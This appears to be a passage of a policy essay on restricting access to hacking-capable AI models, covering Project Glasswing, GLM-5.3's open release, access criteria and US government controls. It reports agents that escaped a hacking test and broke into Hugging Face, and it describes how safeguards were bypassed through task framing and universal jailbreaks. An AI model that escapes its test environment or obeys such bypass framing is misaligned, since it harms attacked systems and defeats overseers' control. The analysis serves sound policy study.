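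According to Axios, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments during the two weeks before it published the weights, while it strengthened the model's safety controls. Defenders who take 4.8 months on average have only a 9% chance of finishing in two weeks. Such a head start might be enough to fix a few urgent flaws, but not to protect many organisations.

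### How far the preferred policy depends on the assumptions

With Commey's baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scores −1.067, only slightly better than immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459 and minimally restricted release −1.955. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as advice, partly because the model capped the window at two years.

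The ranking changes easily. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, such as the groups' speeds, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of openness. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where release with safeguards was best in 33.4%.

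The amount of opportunistic misuse affected whether controlled access was best more than the speed of adversaries did. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% of those in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters for adversaries. Someone who argues for release because China will soon have the same model has therefore not addressed opportunistic misuse, which may be the larger part of the problem.

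Commey also fixed the order of the policies' benefits, so controlled access always ranks lowest unless the benefits are all equal. A person who doubts that open weights bring larger benefits would reject many of the results. The model is more useful as a list of what to measure. Commey names six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection and how much harm would come from people who could attack only after a public release.

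### What Glasswing's members found

By 22 May 2026, about six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

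By October, Anthropic's count had grown to at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found through the project from April to July, plus another 5,500 from open-source scanning up to October (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). More than 33,000 of them had so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic had survey data from only some of its partners and expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

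Outsiders can do little to check these numbers. In June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* but found "something fishy about the data", and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but that reason does not apply to the number of flaws each partner found or how it counted them.

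Public records offer a partial check. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations with access to Mythos Preview had published, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Whatever share of the rise came from heavier spending, defensive work increased. Companies usually publish a vulnerability when they have a fix ready, so the figures also suggest that large software makers were repairing flaws faster.

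### What defenders fixed

The clearest success was at Mozilla, which fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both more capable models and much better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. So the restricted model was only one reason for the improvement, and others could copy the techniques.

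Other large software makers sped up too. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. In October, Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. We can't tell from that total how many of the flaws Mythos had found, but it shows that a very large company can greatly increase its output of patches.

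Open-source projects had a much harder time. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of them, and its May figures show that few of the serious flaws it found reached the end of the process.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
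| Found to be real and still rated serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked reports that they had asked for | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic gave three reasons why the last figure was low. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many already had more reports than they could handle. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also reports few patches when flaws of every severity are included: Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had confirmed patches for 97.

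Anthropic also wrote that a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, and the project was about six weeks old, so it would leave out any bug that will take six months. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported bugs, which suggests a slower pace. If they had held the reports for a month on average, and an unpatched bug was equally likely to be patched in any given week, writing the patch alone would take six or seven months on average.

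Later figures look worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) follows the public ledger in which Anthropic records what it finds in open-source software. Between 8 September and 2 November, findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966 and those marked as fixed rose from 202 to 217, which is almost 800 new findings for each new fix.

The ledger misses some fixes. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. VulnCheck also sells information about vulnerabilities and has been sceptical of Glasswing from the start. But even if the true number of fixes were ten times the ledger's, fewer than 6% of the findings would have been fixed.

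The ledger also marks about 1,670 findings as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Such a large increase in eight weeks may partly reflect a change in how Anthropic keeps its records. But if VulnCheck is right, Anthropic was losing its exclusive knowledge of some flaws before anyone had used that knowledge to protect users.

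By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, because defenders would fix flaws before attackers learned of them. The count also excludes the tens of thousands of unpublished findings.

Companies can act quickly because they own the code and pay the people who fix it. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product based on a publicly available model, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. An open-source project often has only a few volunteers, who must first work out whether a stranger's report is right. Giving them a better model for finding flaws adds to their backlog. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support towards disclosing and fixing flaws and getting the patches installed,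 and that many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches. Such patches need careful review because they can introduce new security problems, as work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode, cited by The Hacker News, found.

After that, users still have to install each patch. Aspen Digital, a policy programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities rose from 32 to 43 days. Installation takes time because organisations often have to test a patch to make sure it won't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). More patches mean more testing and downtime, so faster discovery may itself have slowed installation.

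No single value of *μ* fits all these defenders. Mozilla belongs near the bottom of the table of success rates, where a few months' head start is plenty. Many open-source projects would need years at their recorded pace, so even a 12-month lead would rarely be enough for them.

### How attackers can use a published fix

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not installed the update. The time between publication and installation is called the patch gap. The WannaCry worm spread during this gap in 2017.

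Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before they send users an update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) explains how GLM-5.3 used that interval in the October tests on Firefox. The model had only information that was public when each version came out, and up to 48 hours to work. It broke into all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. If a user had opened the model's web page, the page would have sent the attacker a file from their computer without the user clicking on anything.

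The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. An attacker would have to pay for some of that preparation, so about $1,000 per release is what another attack would cost someone who is already set up. An attacker who kept up with every release could spread the initial cost over many attacks.

Firefox has several layers of protection, so the attacks on its most recent versions relied on a separate, unpublished flaw as well as on the fixes. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version of 27 October, and this should make similar attacks harder. Attempts against Google's Chrome also cost around $100,000 but failed. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed there. They told the model that the task was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped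 them.

Mythos Preview had done similar work in Anthropic's tests earlier in the year. It built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches and another eight from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. It finished all the Windows exploits within 18 hours. SecurityWeek compares this with Anthropic's estimate that organisations typically take seven days to push a Windows patch to 90% of their enrolled machines, and typically don't force those machines to restart until day 11. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits with their safeguards off, so this ability was never wholly exclusive to Mythos. By October, anyone could download a model that had it.

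Real attackers have become fast too, whether or not they use AI. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes attacks on two programming tools that began about 20 hours (Langflow) and 10 hours (Marimo) after the flaws were disclosed.

A defender-first window can therefore make some users less safe for a time. It produces many fixes, each of which reveals a flaw that attackers might not have found. The risk is small for someone whose browser updates itself within hours, but serious for an organisation that takes 43 days to update. Defenders can shorten the exposure by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Ament and colleagues also advise releasing fixes separately when an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which may still be too slow when the model needs less than two days.

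Commey suggests tying the end of a window to concrete results, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. The Firefox study suggests counting a flaw as fixed only when most users have the update. But a strict rule of this kind could keep a model restricted for years, because some users never update, and adversaries would have a substitute long before the restriction ended.

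### Toner's case for adaptation

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes a broader use of the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her essay predates Mythos Preview, but the argument applies closely to it.

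Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed level of capability. Each new frontier model costs more to train than the last, so only a few companies can build one, and a government can watch them. But an attacker who wants to disable a power grid needs only a model good enough for that task, and reaching any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper. To keep that capability from everyone indefinitely, a government would have to monitor more and more people and ever smaller computers. She thinks such a regime would fail and do great damage to freedom.

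Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. These efforts have worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck once a capability runs on ordinary hardware. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

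Much of the preparation Toner suggests doesn't require a frontier model. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, help them change their security practices, and plan how to recover from a major attack. They could also pay for new defensive tools built on the best models, so that the tools are widely used before attackers catch up. For biological threats, her examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She says she is not an expert in either field and that these ideas are only a sketch.

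Toner does support limited delays that lengthen the buffer, including the usual practice of keeping the newest models closed for a while. Better forecasts would also lengthen it, because people could start preparing before the capability arrived. Forecasting might have been difficult for Mythos, since Anthropic did not set out to train the model's hacking skill.

The most direct objection is that the buffer is too short. An article in War on the Rocks, a site on defence and foreign policy, argues that even the most aggressive investment in defensive AI will not close the gap between attack and defence in the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic expected. Scholars used to blame weak security mainly on poor management by defenders, but the article argues that this no longer applies. Mozilla, a well-run organisation, fixed 14 months' worth of bugs in one month, which counts against such a sweeping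 claim. The objection does look right for underfunded open-source projects, which might benefit more from money for maintainers than from another few months of secrecy.

IAPS, a think tank, argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work than defenders do, and face fewer barriers. A criminal can run an unreliable agent on a stranger's network, but a hospital can't let one rewrite hospital systems without checking the results. Equal access to a model may therefore not benefit both sides equally, which Commey's formula would represent as a low *μ*.

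Another objection is that a one-time defensive push will fail if attackers' abilities keep growing. The Cipher Brief, which covers national security, makes this argument and says defenders have to increase their investment at the same rate. Some adaptations would last, such as faster updates and network designs that limit the damage from a break-in. But a project that fixed every flaw Mythos Preview could find might have to start again when a stronger model appeared.

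Toner concedes that several dangerous capabilities could arrive within a few years of one another, and that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Something close to the second happened with GLM-5.3, whose gains in hacking came from post-training alone. She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience of adapting to those.

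A commenter on Toner's essay asked why society should adapt at the pace set by AI developers if countries could agree to slow down. Slowing frontier development would give defenders more time between new threats. For a capability that already exists, a slowdown would lengthen the buffer only if it also applied to the developers trying to catch up.

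## Who should get access, and who decides

A head start only helps the defenders who get it, so somebody has to decide who does. In April 2026, Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June, the US government also had a say in who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The argument for restricting access

The case for giving a model to selected users first has four premises:

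1. The people the restriction is meant to stop have no adequate substitute.
2. Giving everyone access now would do more harm than good.
3. The selected users can reduce that harm before a substitute arrives.
4. The gatekeeper, meaning whoever decides on access, chooses fairly and can enforce the choice.

The first premise held for the hardest exploits in April 2026, but GLM-5.3 had weakened it by the autumn. The second depends largely on how many people would misuse a model that was easy to get, which nobody has measured. The third was true of Mozilla and other software makers with paid staff, but not of many volunteer projects.

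Someone could accept all three and still object that the wrong people got the model, or that the wrong people chose them. A fair gatekeeper can treat applicants differently, but its criteria should serve the restriction's purpose of reducing harm, and similar applicants should get the same answer. Applicants also need to know the criteria and have some way to challenge a refusal, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeeper follows its own rules.

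To enforce its choice, the gatekeeper has to keep uninvited people out. If the reports about the online forum are right, Anthropic failed to do this on the day it announced Mythos Preview. A gatekeeper that sells a safeguarded version to the public also has to stop customers from bypassing the safeguards, and companies differ in how well they do this. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, researchers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. By the end of June, testers had found none in Claude Fable 5, though they may not have tried equally hard.

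### How OpenAI vets users

Project Glasswing began with a short list of organisations. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). In April, it began expanding the programme to thousands of security professionals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). Users in the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses legitimate security work less often and can analyse compiled software without its source code.

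OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, "but access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". This approach can give access to a competent volunteer whom nobody at the company has heard of. But an identity check reveals little about what people intend, and criminals can steal a verified user's account. Claw Times, a minor news site, reports that OpenAI tried to counter account theft by requiring phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models from June. Even those models were supposed to block some requests, such as help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

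A short list of approved users makes misuse easier to trace but leaves out more people who could do useful work. In April, Anthropic had better reason than OpenAI to keep its list short. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a modified version of a model that OpenAI already sold, so a dishonest user gained less from access to it than from access to Mythos Preview.

### Five criteria and four applicants

A gatekeeper could judge applicants by what they protect, how good their security is, their nationality, whether they can pay, and whether they are publicly accountable. Applicants are publicly accountable if outsiders can find out what they did with the model and impose consequences. The table applies these criteria to four typical applicants.

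| Criterion | Hospital | Volunteer software maintainer | Allied government | Rival AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Patients, using software that others wrote | Everyone who runs the code | Public services and military networks | Its own products and their users |
| Its own security | Often weak | Depends on one person's habits | Usually strong | Usually strong |
| Nationality, if only Americans qualify | Passes, except for foreign staff | Often fails | Fails | Passes if American, except for foreign staff |
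| Ability to pay | Low | Very low | High | High |
| Public accountability | To health regulators | Publishes its code and fixes | To voters, but its spies work in secret | Mainly to shareholders |

The hospital has a lot to protect but can't repair most of the software it runs. If the software's maker has the model, the hospital benefits from the maker's patches without needing access itself. Those patches don't fix mistakes in how the hospital set up its own network, and some old systems no longer get patches from their makers. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* lists such systems among the problems of poorly funded hospitals, schools and utilities. To address these gaps, a security company could run the model on the hospital's behalf, or the hospital could receive only finished results, as in the route Anthropic opened in August, and its weak security would matter much less.

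*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Hospitals may also have legal reasons to want these tools. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (Simon, Silverstein and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, predicts that people who sue after a data breach will cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what reasonable security looks like. A hospital might then have to explain why it lacked such a tool, even if a gatekeeper had refused it access.

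A volunteer maintainer may have the strongest claim of the four, because one repair can protect everyone who installs it. The curl project never got direct access to Mythos Preview. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, is Swedish, so a rule that admitted only Americans would exclude him even though American companies and agencies run his code. Few volunteers could afford long runs of Mythos 5. Free access would solve that, but it would help a maintainer with a backlog of reports more if it included tested patches and money for the time spent reviewing them.

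Allied governments had little access at first, though they defend networks that the United States often depends on and run much of the same software. According to Just Security, European governments felt sidelined and asked why a private American company was making decisions affecting their national security. The Trump administration reportedly opposed Anthropic's plan to add 70 more organisations to Glasswing, but Anthropic expanded the programme abroad in June. An allied government might also use the model to spy, as the NSA reportedly does, and Anthropic would have trouble checking what a foreign intelligence service did with it.

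A nationality rule also leaves out civilians in hostile countries. Just Security points out that Chinese and Russian companies will stay exposed to such attacks unless they buy software and services from companies inside the access programmes. That gives their governments another reason to develop or copy such a model quickly, which would shorten the lead the rule was meant to protect.

A developer can reasonably give access to a rival whose software is widely used. Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's, but it was one of Glasswing's launch partners because a flaw in its software could harm a vast number of people. A rival might distil the model or study it for commercial reasons, but the developer can limit this risk by allowing only security work and monitoring for unusual use. A small AI company without any widely used software has a weaker claim to a hacking tool. But if its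 large competitors get new models months early, a programme meant to improve security will also give them a commercial advantage.

The programme's purpose is protection, so whether an applicant gets help should depend mostly on what it protects. The applicant's security should determine the form of that help, which can range from finished patches to direct use of the capability. Inability to pay is a reason for a subsidy. Every user with direct access should have to account for what it does with the capability. Nationality is a poor substitute for any of these criteria, though a government may reasonably exclude the agencies of a hostile state.

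Toh and Jain compare three ways to apply the criteria. Developers can sort models and users under their own published rules, regulators can set thresholds in law, or an independent body can certify the decisions. Developers act fast, but nobody verifies their choices. Legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain recommend an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, which would take the decision away from companies with a product to sell. But the institute would be less independent of the government that funds it, and an allied country might not trust the institute any more than it trusted Anthropic.

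### Z.ai's delay and the dispute over open weights

In August 2026, Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit features of GLM-5.3 to vetted partners and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects and argued that a world with open attack surfaces needs open defenses too.

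Z.ai's approach has one advantage over Glasswing. The favoured partners had exclusive access for only two weeks before everyone else could have the same model, so nobody had to trust Z.ai to go on choosing fairly. But two weeks is too short for most defenders to act. Once the weights were public, anyone could run the model and remove its refusals, so the rule about vetted partners applied only to Z.ai's own service.

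On 17 August, during the delay, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with nearly state-of-the-art hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3's weak results on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, and Epoch AI's October tests on Firefox support Brockman's concern.

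OpenAI sells closed models, so Brockman had a commercial interest in the warning. Keeping a model closed also does not make it safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's, and they had escaped from a test of their hacking skills.

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, draws the opposite lesson from that attack. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate it, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, told reporters that this was overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. SaferAI had found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

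Each of them is right about a different group. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to switch to an open model quickly. A hospital usually has neither, so an open model might help its attackers long before it helped the hospital. A trusted-access programme that could approve the victim of an attack within an hour would address much of Delangue's objection without giving the attackers access.

### Safety and commercial advantage

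Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, writes in The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* that Anthropic's limits on hacking and bioweapons seem well justified. He objects to another restriction in Claude Fable 5, which kept developers from using the model's full abilities to build competing language models. At first, Anthropic weakened the model's answers to people doing such research and did not tell them. After a backlash, it agreed to disclose when it did this, but kept the restriction.

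Ng compares this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools. He also notes that Anthropic itself built on open research, including the paper his former team at Google freely published on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Anthropic's argument that it would be unsafe for others to make such advances "rang hollow" to him.

His example supports the charge of self-interest better than Glasswing does, because a limit on AI research directly protects Anthropic from competitors, while a limit on hacking protects third parties from attack regardless of who sells the model. The research limit might also slow the spread of dangerous models, but customers could not tell which reason mattered more, and Anthropic made self-interest easier to suspect by hiding the restriction.

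OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked Anthropic's approach as "incredible marketing", comparing it to telling people that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell them a bomb shelter for $100 million. Anthropic was in fact giving its partners up to $100 million in credits, but a company can lose money on a programme and still gain from it overall. Just Security expects that organisations without access may move to cloud services run by the few companies that have it. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell such services, so they could gain customers from Anthropic's restriction.

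A restriction can therefore serve both safety and profit. To judge it, one can ask whether it would still make sense if a nonprofit owned the model. The April 2026 limits on exploit building pass this test, but secretly giving worse answers to AI researchers does not.

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

Executive Order 14409 directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its new model is a "covered frontier model", a status that depends on the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises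 a mandatory licence.

The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test, though he has to consult the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA has two interests in the same model, because it helps to protect American networks and also breaks into foreign ones. For up to 30 days, the government could be the only outsider with access to a new model, which would give the NSA a NOBUS capability during that time. The order requires rules on how the government may use a model in this period but doesn't say what they should be.

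Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went much further. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic a directive under export control law that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including American defenders who used Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed ways to check users' nationality.

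The government had learned of a report describing how Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

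If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive failed on the first premise, since anyone who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers did had several substitutes. The government may have feared that a method that worked on a minor task would lead to one that unlocked the rest of the model. That would have been a reasonable concern three days after release, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account.

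Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted ordinary customers' harmless programming work more often. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a letter described by Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned the next day.

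The legal basis was doubtful. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

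### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

While Anthropic's models were still under the controls, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview and told the government which partners were taking part. It also said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later.

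Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but decided not to publish it. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that know its contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the 30-day review, the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The public doesn't know the threshold for a covered model or who counts as a trusted partner, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

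Companies outside the meetings were unhappy. Some in the industry told Semafor that firms that had not seen the framework might not join because they knew too little about it. A small developer that was not invited could therefore miss the chance to have its model reviewed or to propose its own partners.

Foreign governments did not know whether they would get access either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any of them would qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not answer. Ng reported that the June directive had already started discussions in many capitals about how to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. He expects these governments to invest in alternatives, as China did when the United States restricted its supply of chips. Open-weight models are the most obvious alternative,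 so a government that tries to keep a capability exclusive may increase demand for models that nobody controls.

The framework doesn't restrict open models after their release, and Chinese developers have no reason to take part. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework relies on companies that want the government's favor, and "China doesn't care about that." The review therefore covers closed American models, whose developers can already monitor and ban users, but not open models, which nobody can recall. The government could hardly do otherwise with a voluntary scheme, but the framework can therefore delay a capability only until a foreign developer matches it.

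### Is it a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He makes the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does. Conner writes that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although no single step amounts to licensing. He thinks that after what happened to Anthropic, no company could regard a White House request as voluntary.

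People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as an involuntary approval regime, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The description is largely accurate for June and July. Anthropic could not serve its foreign customers without the government's permission, and OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. Altman announced the limited preview as "bad news", which suggests that OpenAI would have preferred to refuse. But Anthropic was under a legal order, while OpenAI agreed to a request, though Conner infers from the timing that OpenAI felt threatened. The clearest test would be a company that refused such a request and released its model anyway.

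The word "system" is less accurate than the rest of the phrase, because a normal licence has published conditions and an applicant can appeal against a refusal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June directive the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after customers already relied on the model. An article in Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a new law, or an existing power that the order does not invoke, to create a mandatory scheme lawfully. The administration avoided that problem by keeping the scheme voluntary, but this left companies with less protection than a licensing law would normally give them.

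Other commentators are more favourable. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the plan for a government test of dangerous capability, and its only criticism is that reviews are not mandatory. A columnist at Semafor thinks the secrecy hides very little, because officials have barely begun to work out how to evaluate these models. That may well be true, but it makes the secrecy harder to defend, because outside experts could help officials develop the tests, and officials could publish the procedure while keeping the test questions classified.

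Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model quickly, but he worries that a president could use the same power to reward friends. Under secret rules, for example, the administration could count one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not be sure that security was the only motive for the June directive. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, provided that they are disclosed and that both the courts can review them and Congress can overrule them.

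Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. A large developer can more easily afford to comply with such a law than a small one, so this position, too, is partly self-interested. Still, published criteria and a right of appeal would better satisfy the fourth premise than the present arrangement, in which companies and officials privately decide who gets access.

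### A rule for ending restrictions

Neither Glasswing nor the June order came with a rule for deciding when a capability no longer needs restricting. Anthropic's proposed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, could supply one. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On the first criterion, a jailbreak scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same thing.

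This reasoning, which Anthropic used against the government in June, also applies to Anthropic's own restrictions. By design, Fable 5's filters block many requests that are probably harmless, including some that other companies' models answer freely. Anthropic accepts this as a safety margin, but it becomes harder to justify as more substitutes appear.

The definition of exclusive capability given earlier could provide a workable rule for lifting restrictions. For each restricted task, an outside tester would regularly measure the cost of doing the task with models that anyone can get. Once that cost fell to within *k* times the cost with the restricted model, the gatekeeper would have to lift the restriction on that task or publish its reasons for keeping it. For example, GLM-5.3 built Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 per release. If the restricted model could do it for $200 (an invented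 figure), the substitute would cost five times as much. The gatekeeper would then have to lift or justify the restriction if *k* were 10, but not if *k* were 3. A low *k* suits a restriction aimed at criminals with many small targets, since the extra cost would deter many of these criminals.

A substitute matters only if the people whose misuse is feared can get it, so a rival's restricted model doesn't count. Once an open-weight model is good enough to be a substitute, attackers may already have the capability while some defenders are still waiting for access. Whoever controls access should therefore admit those defenders at once, even before opening the model to the public.

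Judging each task separately also avoids an all-or-nothing decision. By August 2026, for example, restrictions on finding flaws were harder to defend than restrictions on building exploits, because GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building them.

One objection is that this rule lets the least cautious developer decide for everybody, since all the others may follow if one company publishes a dangerous model. The objection has some force, because a polished service that anyone can use would attract people who would never set up an open model themselves. A substitute therefore justifies opening a monitored service sooner than it justifies publishing weights, because the developer can restrict the service again if misuse rises.

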